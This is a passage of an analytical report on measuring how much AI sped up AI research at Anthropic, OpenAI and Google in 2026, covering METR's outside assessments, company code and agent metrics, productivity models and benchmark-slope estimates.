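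Among people outside the companies, evaluators see the most of these models. For its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read their written reasoning. Each company could approve what non-public evidence appeared in the report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free access to their models.

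For its later assessment of Anthropic, METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal scores, compute figures and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models for this assessment, though it separately tested an early version of Model 3 for the Mythos 5.2 system card. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data.

METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had cut material and which conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder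 to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

McCandlish's argument is reasonable if the missing evidence explains how to speed up research. It's less convincing for facts that would mainly help outsiders measure the gap, such as when staff first used a model or how much compute they run it with. METR's acceleration assessment covers only Anthropic, and outsiders don't have even a redacted version of this evidence for OpenAI's and Google's unreleased models.

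## 2026: What AI companies measured inside their own research

Outsiders can't use the companies' internal models, but in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published figures on how much of their own research AI was doing. Most count activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent time, and a few count successes. Unlike METR's trial of developers, none of them compares similar work done with and without AI.

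| Company | What it measured | Result | Who or what rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of new code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Code records |
| Anthropic | Code output per contributor | 8 times the 2021–2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Code records |
| Anthropic | How much Claude speeds up a piece of training code | About 3x, later 52x | A timer |
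| Anthropic | Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic's own models |
| OpenAI | Agents' success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% in March, 46% in October 2026 | An AI classifier |
| OpenAI | Agent working time per researcher per day | 0.5 workdays in May, 5.7 in October 2026 | Usage records |
| OpenAI | What a team would give up to keep its agents | 40% of its staff or 30% of its compute | 101 employees |

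### Anthropic's code counts

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company accepted in May 2026. Such a share is a poor measure of how much faster research is going. If engineers had Claude type what they would have typed anyway, its share would approach 100 percent while research went only slightly faster. The share also changes slowly near the top, since going from 80 to 90 percent means Claude writes more than twice as much code for each line a person writes.

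Output per person is more informative. According to Anthropic, the average contributor added 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021–2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second.

The two figures are hard to reconcile if Claude's share was close to 80 percent. If total output rose eightfold and people wrote a fifth of it, they wrote 1.6 times as much code by hand as before. Handwritten code could have declined only if Claude's share was above 87.5 percent, which is consistent with "more than 80 percent." Some lines recorded as written by people may also have been written by AI.

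An eightfold increase in code can produce a smaller increase in research, because researchers also read, plan, run experiments and interpret results. If coding took half their time and each project still needed the same amount of other work, they could finish only twice as many projects even if AI made coding instantaneous.

The extra code may also be less valuable. AI often needs more lines than a person for the same task, and because code is now easier to produce, people build minor tools they would never have written by hand. Some of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code rather than research. Anthropic's average covers everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, including people outside research.

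### From code to researcher productivity

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the labor uplift of Anthropic's researchers from the eightfold figure. He published the result as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed with it.

Kwa divides research into code, *C*, and everything else, *N*. In his simplest version,

research output = *C*^*a* × *N*^(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. He sets *a* to 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If AI helps only with coding, *C* grows eightfold, *N* stays the same, and output grows by the square root of 8, or 2.8 times. If coding took only 30 percent of the time, the uplift would be 1.9x.

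This formula assumes that researchers keep dividing their time in the same way. But they might use the time AI saves for other work, or write more code because it has become so cheap. Kwa therefore adds an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which here measures how easily code can replace other research work. Let *s* be how many times faster people code with AI, *U* the labor uplift and *M* the growth in code output. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, then for any *σ* other than 1,

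*U* = (*a* × *s*^(*σ* − 1) + 1 − *a*)^(1 ÷ (*σ* − 1))

*M* = *s*^*σ* × *U*^(1 − *σ*)

*M* is 8 and *a* is 0.5, so for each value of *σ* we can solve for the other two quantities:

| *σ* | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.6x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

The uplift hardly changes. If code is a good replacement for other work, researchers spend most of the day coding. The worse a replacement it is, the more time they move to other work, and the larger the coding speedup needed to explain so much code. Kwa considers values below 0.5 implausible because they require a coding speedup of more than 23x and leave researchers spending less than 17 percent of their time on code. At zero, output could not grow eightfold, because moving all coding time to other work could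 at most double that work, and useful code could not grow any faster.

These results assume that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (range 1.22 to 2.57). If Claude inflates line counts by the same factor, the eightfold increase in output shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to 2.1x. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines as needed, and that about half the code might be nearly worthless. Under those assumptions, useful code rises only about 2.5-fold and the uplift is 1.6x.

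Kwa replies that Claude was already writing most of the code when output rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level, and that its later versions don't seem much wordier, so wordiness probably explains little of that rise. His reply is weaker against the second problem, because people may build more and more minor tools as code gets easier to produce.

AI may also speed up routine code more than the difficult code that matters most. Suppose half the old code was routine, and AI increased routine output 13.6 times but difficult output only 2.4 times. Total output would still rise eightfold. If both kinds were equally valuable and neither could easily replace the other, the labor uplift would be 2.4x, or 1.9x after correcting for wordiness.

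Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2x, with 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate. By the square-root rule, a labor uplift of 2.5x makes software improve about 1.6 times as fast. If software supplies half of progress, overall progress becomes 1.3 times as fast, or 1.13 times as fast with his colleague's lower figure.

Eightfold code output is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. Kwa agrees. He estimates that research would go twice as fast at a labor uplift of about 3.5x, because he gives labor slightly more weight than compute and leaves growth in compute out of his measure.

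### The training-code task and the automation index

Anthropic also timed how much its models could speed up a program that trains an AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3x to about 52x. This measurement doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own work, which they may exaggerate. But the task has a precise goal, and a model can check every attempt within the test. Researchers don't have these advantages when they choose between two lines of research.

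A 52x speedup on the test can't carry over to Anthropic's main training runs, since that would be like having 52 times as much training compute. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the main training code. Even a 10 percent speedup of that code would be valuable, but the test doesn't show whether Claude can find one.

The automation index covers more of the research process. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" work that reaches the fourth level on Anthropic's scale of automation, where people still supervise. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to rate the work.

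The underlying change may have been more gradual than the increase in the index, which counts only work that crosses a threshold. If Claude was just below that threshold on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of them over it. Improvements in work that remains below the threshold would not raise the index.

If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no human time and AI didn't help with the rest, people could spend all their time on the other 74 percent. They would be 1.35 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.74), software would improve about 1.16 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.08 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if supervision takes a lot of time or if Claude mostly leads work that nobody would otherwise have done.

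### METR's criticism of the staff survey

Companies can survey their staff about how useful AI is, instead of inferring its effect on research from code. Anthropic relied partly on such a survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

METR criticized the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse choice of answers. If a company asks 15 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher and all of them say no, as many as 18 percent of its staff might still think it could, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With so few people, counting even one missing answer as a "no", as Anthropic did, can affect the result. Yes-or-no answers also can't show that a model has gone from doing a fifth of someone's work to doing half.

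METR cited its own research showing that people judge such things badly. It recommended using a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options, and collecting other evidence that might reveal changes earlier. It also objected that Anthropic's argument focused on full automation, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before then.

METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. This evidence supports the judgment about catastrophe but not an estimate of speed, because a model can help researchers a good deal without automating a field.

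### OpenAI's reports on research acceleration

In *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September 6, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition gives no success rate, so an agent that completed such a task one time in four might qualify. A person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed.

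The post also described rapid growth in AI use. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and agents across the research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. Until June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. But an agent may produce a day's worth of research in eight hours or none, and the dollar figures also rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model.

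Willison (2026) noticed that spending jumped in late July and guessed that researchers had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had it for about five weeks before the public release began, slightly longer than the four-week minimum estimated earlier. But OpenAI was restricting some of its Astra experiments at the time, so the guess needs confirmation.

The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. This is a more direct measure of research progress than lines of code, but OpenAI pointed out that its supply of compute had also grown. The count also doesn't measure how much researchers learned, and a researcher could raise it by splitting one large experiment into ten small ones. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as these figures.

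OpenAI sorted its agents' output by research activity. Output in every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. Researchers also posted fewer requests for technical help on one of the main support channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions. Agents were apparently removing many small delays while people still chose what to study.

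OpenAI's safety restrictions on Astra could have provided better evidence. On August 7, the company limited where Astra could run, and the computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59 percent in the following week. Experiments with other models used about 85 percent of the freed computing power. The published figures cover only this shift in computing power. If OpenAI had also measured how much slower the affected teams made discoveries, it could have estimated how much the better model helped them.

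### The November update

In a second post, *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI reported that agents' success rate had risen from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for systems that run finished models. The overall rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If they delegated only monitoring and this last kind of coding, the overall success rate would be 36 percent with monitoring as a fifth of the tasks and 52 percent with monitoring as half, even though the agents would be no better at either kind of work.

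OpenAI acknowledged that changes in delegation might explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such changes can also hide progress, because researchers who trust a better agent with harder problems will see more failures than if they had kept giving it the old ones.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what their teams would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of the staff or, in a separate question, 30 percent of the compute. These answers can be turned into rough speed estimates:

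- If 60 percent of the staff with agents are as good as the full staff without them, the labor uplift is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7x. Software then improves 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is 1.15 times as fast.
- If 70 percent of the compute is enough with agents, the square-root rule implies that software improves 1 ÷ √0.7, or about 1.2 times, as fast. Overall progress is then 1.1 times as fast.

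Both results are modest, and they are fairly close even though OpenAI asked the questions separately. They are still opinions about a hypothetical choice. A team forced to shrink would probably lose its least productive members first. The 40 percent of staff it lost would then have done less than 40 percent of the work, so the uplift would be below 1.7x.

Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a 2024 model and a mid-career engineer. This suggests that they value the newest model's improvement over the 2024 model more than one engineer's help, but not whether they value it slightly more or far more.

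Researchers mostly credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had found key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are only a few recollections, but they concern research taste rather than coding.

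OpenAI also measured the resulting models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com, reports that frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's own estimate was 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about a sixth higher, which different test sets or starting dates could explain. Agent working time per researcher grew elevenfold in about five months.

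This is good evidence that progress doesn't rise in proportion to agent use. It is weaker evidence that agents had no effect, because a trend fitted over more than a year responds slowly to a change in the last few months, and ideas that researchers tested in September wouldn't reach finished models until later.

### Google's figures

Google reported less of a change. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

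Alongside its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, Google also published a chart of how often AI completes real research tasks of different lengths. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it doesn't show change over time. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reviewed the safety report and complained that he often could not tell what its scores meant.

### Real tasks and benchmark tasks

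Ramez Naam, who had already criticized the use of METR's time horizons, used these charts to test benchmark-based forecasts. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about 9 minutes long at Google. He compares these figures with the time horizons expected from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule that the 80 percent horizon doubles with every five points. The expected horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as his estimates.

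A 33-fold difference is about five doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach today's benchmark time horizon on real tasks in about 20 months. Forecast dates would move later, but the speed of progress would stay the same. Naam also disputes the speed, because he finds that the 80 percent length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or AI 2027 implied.

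His adjustment raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The companies' documents support some allowance. OpenAI's classifier has to judge real conversations, and in September the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which removes some unclear requests but not necessarily the impossible ones. Google's nine-minute figure seems to include no such allowance, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

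OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of how much the adjustment matters. If we place its two groups of tasks at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit the same kind of curve that METR uses, we get these lengths at 80 percent success:

| Share of tasks that no AI could have completed | March | October | Benchmark estimate divided by October length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 32 |
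| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 20 |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 12 |

The October figure without any allowance happens to match Naam's adjusted one. He started from a lower number, so agents probably fail at short tasks more often than this curve predicts. The curve extends far below the two-hour tasks it starts from, so it tests how sensitive the result is rather than giving a better estimate.

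The 80 percent length is very sensitive to the share of tasks assumed to be impossible. If a fifth are impossible, even a perfect AI succeeds only 80 percent of the time at any length. The gap with benchmarks remains large in every row, so Naam is right about the level. The slow growth is less certain, because between March and October the 80 percent length grew by about a quarter with no allowance for impossible tasks, but more than doubled if a fifth were impossible.

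The choice of success rate matters as much. On the same curve, with no allowance, the task length at 50 percent success rose from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. That is only slightly slower than the four-month doubling forecasters had taken from METR's series. An 80 percent standard is right for someone who needs reliable agents, but faults unrelated to the model strongly affect the results.

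### Replies to the comparison

One reply is that the companies and METR may be timing different kinds of people. METR times skilled programmers who are usually new to the code, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If the companies estimate times for their own experts, a 16-minute task at OpenAI might take more than two and a half hours on METR's scale. That tenfold adjustment would shrink the gaps from factors of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4, which is seven or eight months of progress at the four-month doubling rate.

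Naam acknowledges this difference but argues that the gaps he reports are too large for it to explain. It is also unclear whether the difference fully applies at OpenAI, because the company's September post describes the length only as the estimated time a human would take. If the classifier estimated the time for an ordinary programmer, the correction should be smaller.

A second reply is that researchers choose harder tasks as models improve, which could make real-world progress look slow. Naam's trend combines changes in the models with changes in how people use them. OpenAI could separate the two by giving the March and October models the same sample of real requests.

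The third reply accepts his numbers but questions what they imply about research speed. Suppose a researcher's eight-hour day consists of 32 tasks of 15 minutes each, and agents complete 80 percent of them. Checking each result takes three minutes, or 96 minutes in all, and redoing the failures takes another 96. The day's work then takes a little over three hours, which makes the researcher 2.5 times as productive, even though no agent works alone on anything longer than 15 minutes. Real research doesn't divide so neatly into short tasks, and a wrong result that nobody catches can delay the work by days.

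In that example, the company still needs its researchers because every result passes through one of them. Short task lengths are therefore weak evidence about how much AI speeds up research now, but stronger evidence about when companies will have an automated coder, which has to complete long tasks without researchers' help.

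## November 2026: An outside assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

In an assessment published on November 5, 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year or two earlier. The companies' figures on code and agents mostly measure how much work AI does, and don't show whether the resulting models are improving faster.

Few people had expected such a large change. METR thinks a marked acceleration would be surprising because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute. Some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to make up for both. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

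### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They saw model scores, staff surveys, and data on compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. They also saw Anthropic's own attempts to credit progress to particular employees. The interviews covered topics agreed in advance and left out the most sensitive ones.

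METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew the most there about measuring the acceleration. The two collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. METR could hardly have understood the internal numbers without their help, but this meant much of its context came from employees of the company it was assessing.

Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public can check the benchmark trend much better than the reasoning about its causes. thezvi thinks the published trend is only the part of the case that METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its team disagreed about them. Outsiders therefore can't assume that the full report would be more convincing.

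### How two slopes give 1.9x

METR's main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The figure is a ratio of two slopes. Let *t* be the time in years since a chosen break date, so that it is negative before the break, and let *S* be a model's score. A two-slope fit assumes that

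*S* = *a* + *b*₁ × *t* before the break, and *S* = *a* + *b*₂ × *t* after it.

Here *a* is the score at the break, *b*₁ is the old pace and *b*₂ is the new one. A computer finds the values that bring the two lines closest to all the scores, and the acceleration is *b*₂ ÷ *b*₁. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post that redraws METR's chart, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing 29 by 1.9 gives an old pace of about 15 points a year.

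NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a simpler version of the result, in which Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

Todd reports that Anthropic had apparently anchored its index to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. An error like this would not change the ratio of the two slopes, because adding the same number of points to every score changes neither slope, and stretching the scale multiplies both by the same factor.

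### Start date, baseline and choice of models

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 allows for noise in the scores but assumes that two straight lines describe them correctly. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", but METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3x or 3x.

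The break date matters because the second slope averages everything after it. Suppose Anthropic's models improved by 15 points a year until April 2026 and by 30 points a year after that. A fit that breaks in October 2025 mixes six slow months with six fast ones and shows an acceleration of roughly 1.5x, while a fit to the same scores that breaks in April shows 2x. An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the most striking one can also find an acceleration in pure noise.

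The baseline matters just as much, because METR divides the recent pace by it. With a recent pace of 29 points a year, a baseline of 18 would give 1.6x and a baseline of 12 would give 2.4x. METR's overall judgment compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025, and METR lists reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Several published estimates differ mainly in which models they include:

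| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5x |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model | 1.7x |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9x |
| METR, with other developers' models added | 1.4x |
| dprkay, with a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview | 1.63x |
| dprkay, with the faster trend starting ten weeks after an early Mythos Preview | 1.69x |

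Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the rise from 1.7x to 1.9x to the new internal models. These models are at the end of the trend line, where a few high scores change the slope most.

The estimate depends on the models' dates as well as their scores. If an analyst dates released models by their release but internal models by the end of training, two months before they would have been released, 14 months of progress appear to take 12. The pace then looks about 17 percent faster than it was. That would be more than enough to turn 1.7x into 1.9x, so anyone repeating the calculation should date every model from the same event.

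Model size also affects the trend. dprkay fitted the Opus models without the larger Mythos ones and got 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suspects the Opus models were partly catching up by training on Mythos outputs. A developer can do that only after it has built the larger model, so part of the Opus trend may be temporary.

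### The steadier public index

The best models' scores on the public Epoch Capabilities Index show nothing close to a doubling in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year since late 2024 includes scores up to September 2026, and OpenAI's figure of 16.4 is only slightly higher.

Epoch AI's trend covers a longer period, but a change as large as the one in AECI would still show up in it. If the best score had risen by 14 points in the first year and 29 in the second, the average would be about 21 points a year.

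Release delays cannot explain the whole difference either. By the formula for changing delays, internal growth of 29 points a year produces public growth of 15 points only if the delay grows by almost six months during the year. The known delays for Anthropic's models in 2026 ranged from about one to four months. Even if the delay had grown by four months, public models would have improved by about 19 points.

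Differences in what the two indexes test probably explain some of the rest. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index has more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, while scores at the top end of Epoch AI's depend mainly on mathematics. He recommended watching Anthropic's index most closely, because coding and agentic skills matter more for automating AI research. That is a good reason to take AECI seriously as a warning about takeoff, but its focus on those skills also means the 1.9x may not apply to AI capabilities in general.

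thezvi thinks the scores of newer, unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the usual rate, though he concedes that one could argue for this from public models alone. On November 20, METR published a separate study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). It finds fast progress in skills that matter for AI research, but also finds those skills harder to measure than before.

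### Whether Anthropic was catching up

A company that is behind can improve faster than the leaders by copying methods that already work, until it catches up. Todd raised this possibility in May 2026, when Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index but seemed on trend on Epoch AI's.

A commenter on his post explained that the two results used the same data. Ramez Naam had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and compared them with models from every developer. A model could be well above Anthropic's old trend and still be on the industry's trend, because Anthropic had been behind.

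Closing the gap with the industry's best model could explain about a third of the 14 extra points Anthropic gained in the year after October 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 15 points a year, the industry's best model would have reached about 157.5 in February 2026 and 160 in April. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 153 in February, was 4.5 points below that line, and Mythos Preview, at about 161 in April, was slightly above it. The estimate assumes that Anthropic was also 4.5 points behind in October 2025. Without those 4.5 points, its pace would have been about 1.6 times the old one. The two scales don't match exactly, so these figures are rough.

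Catching up explains less of Anthropic's progress after April, when it no longer had an obvious gap to close but the Mythos models kept improving at 27 to 29 points a year. The 1.4x figure that METR found when it included all developers is consistent with Anthropic first catching up and then also improving faster than the industry had before.

### Whether a single larger model caused the jump

Mythos Preview's improvement over earlier models could also have been a one-time gain from an unusually large training run. Todd noted that the model cost about five times as much to use as earlier ones, which suggests it was about five times as large. Anthropic can't make its models five times larger every few months.

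A large enough one-time jump would reproduce METR's result without any lasting change in the rate of progress. If Anthropic's models had improved by the usual 15 points and a bigger model had added 14 more, the year's gain would be 29 points and the acceleration 1.9x, but the next year's gain would be 15 points again.

According to dprkay, METR's analysis is evidence against such a jump being the whole explanation. But a jump combined with a steeper trend fits the scores well, and in that case the later trend is 1.63 times as steep as the one before Mythos. If the old pace was about 15 points a year, Anthropic should expect to gain around 25 points in the next year rather than 29. The difference is modest, but a gain of 29 would suggest that the company has doubled its pace, while 25 would suggest that it had one exceptional year on top of a smaller acceleration.

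### Why METR rules out faster growth of training compute

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing quickly during the baseline period, so the baseline slope includes the effect of that growth. Compute could have made the slope steeper only by growing faster than it did then.

Suppose compute and software each supplied half of the old 15 points a year, and training compute quadrupled every year. If software still supplied 7.5 points, compute would have to supply 21.5 to bring the total to 29, and training compute would have to grow more than fiftyfold in a year. METR had Anthropic's records for the various kinds of training and would have noticed growth that large.

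dprkay points out that this finding may rule out only faster growth, and not a single increase. Mythos Preview could still have had a larger share of the available compute than the models around it. To explain its lead over Opus 4.7 without a jump, dprkay suggests, one might have to assume that Mythos Preview was on the usual compute trend and that the later Opus models were well below it.

### Hiring and experiment compute

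Other inputs to research were also growing. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another wrote that they favored an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

Hiring alone is unlikely to explain much. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. If growth rose from the bottom of that range to the top, Anthropic would have a third more researchers after a year than it otherwise would. By the square-root rule, software would then improve 1.15 times as fast. Software supplies half of progress, so overall progress would be about 1.08 times as fast. The effect would be larger if the new employees were unusually good.

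Experiment compute could matter more. METR's firm conclusion is about training compute, but Anthropic also needs chips to test ideas. If Anthropic had twice the experiment compute its earlier trend implied, software would improve 1.41 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.2 times as fast. With the extra hiring included, overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast.

The baseline already includes steady growth in inputs, so inputs can explain the acceleration only if they grew faster than before. Faster growth could account for a moderate part of it, but inputs would have to rise far above their earlier trend to account for all of it.

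### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration, tentatively about 80 percent. It based this judgment on interviews, surveys and internal documents, and on ruling out training compute as an explanation. Readers can't reconstruct the estimate because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence.

The 80 percent refers to the added speed. If Anthropic now moves twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the added 1x, so the acceleration attributable to AI is about 1.7x.

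Both the overall figure and the share are uncertain, and the result depends on both:

| Overall acceleration | 50% due to AI | 80% due to AI | All due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.13x | 1.23x | 1.3x |
| 1.4x | 1.17x | 1.3x | 1.4x |
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.67x | 2x |
| 3x | 1.5x | 2.1x | 3x |

METR wrote that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, which seems right. According to Todd, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers in February 2026 was that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. Even if that estimate is accurate, it implies an overall acceleration of only 1.2x. The models released that winter also came from research done months earlier, with weaker AI help.

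This makes a single straight line since October 2025 somewhat awkward to explain. If overall progress was 1.9 times as fast throughout the year while AI's contribution rose from 1.2x to 1.6x, the contribution from other causes must have fallen from about 1.6x to 1.2x at just the rate needed to keep the line straight. That could happen if a larger model gave Anthropic a temporary boost early in the year. dprkay instead proposes that Anthropic moved about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently. The other causes could then have stayed near 1.2x while AI's contribution grew.

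dprkay's version needs fewer coincidences, and METR also mentions evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. But the error bars are large, and a curve fits a few noisy points more easily than a line does. If the pace really is still rising, 1.9x is an average that understates the speed in October.

### The staff polls

The most dramatic numbers in the assessment come from informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's chat system. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one employee doesn't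 speed up the whole company by the same amount.

By the square-root rule, a labor uplift of 12x would make overall progress 2.2 times as fast, an uplift of 6x would make it 1.7 times as fast, and an uplift of 4x would make it 1.5 times as fast. The first two figures help explain how METR could call the surveys consistent with a doubling, but the surveys support a doubling only if employees exaggerate by less than about a third.

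People's answers also depend on what the question asks. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant said AI made them three times as fast, but participants said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two measures can differ because someone who finishes a minor task ten times as fast may gain very little. The same participants estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, a much slower rise than in Anthropic's polls.

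If employees exaggerate by a similar factor each time, the change between polls may be more informative than the level. Thomas Kwa's central estimate of Anthropic's labor uplift in the second quarter was 2.5x. If that doubled by October, as the poll answers did, uplift would be 5x and AI would be making overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. That is close to the 1.7x implied by METR's estimates. But the second poll covered only users of the best internal model, who may gain more from AI than their colleagues, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

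METR also heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although some evidence suggested that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. If that is right, Anthropic has doubled or nearly doubled its pace while people still supply the key ideas.

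### Tuning to benchmarks

AECI measures the kind of progress that companies can train for most directly, because a computer or another model can grade its tasks and companies can use similar tasks in reinforcement learning. Scores could therefore rise faster even if performance on open-ended work doesn't improve as much. METR lists this focus on checkable tasks among the main reasons it might have overstated the acceleration.

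Suppose for simplicity that the index averaged two equal groups of tasks, checkable ones and all others. If the pace on checkable tasks rose from 15 points a year to 43 and the pace on the others stayed at 15, the index would rise by 29 points a year. Anthropic would show a 1.9x acceleration even though progress on half the tasks had not sped up.

Keeping a benchmark private prevents models from seeing the answers in advance, but they can still be trained on similar problems. Data on real use would be a better check, but Naam complains that Anthropic has not published any as detailed as OpenAI's, which makes the question harder to settle for Anthropic, where the acceleration seems largest.

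AECI could also understate the acceleration. METR says that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects outside the tests. dprkay adds that benchmark developers respond to progress by writing harder tests, which may make any index's growth look more linear than the growth of the abilities it measures. Neither point shows that the pace of real capability progress has doubled, but both are reasons not to treat 1.9x as an upper limit.

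### No clear bottleneck for a year

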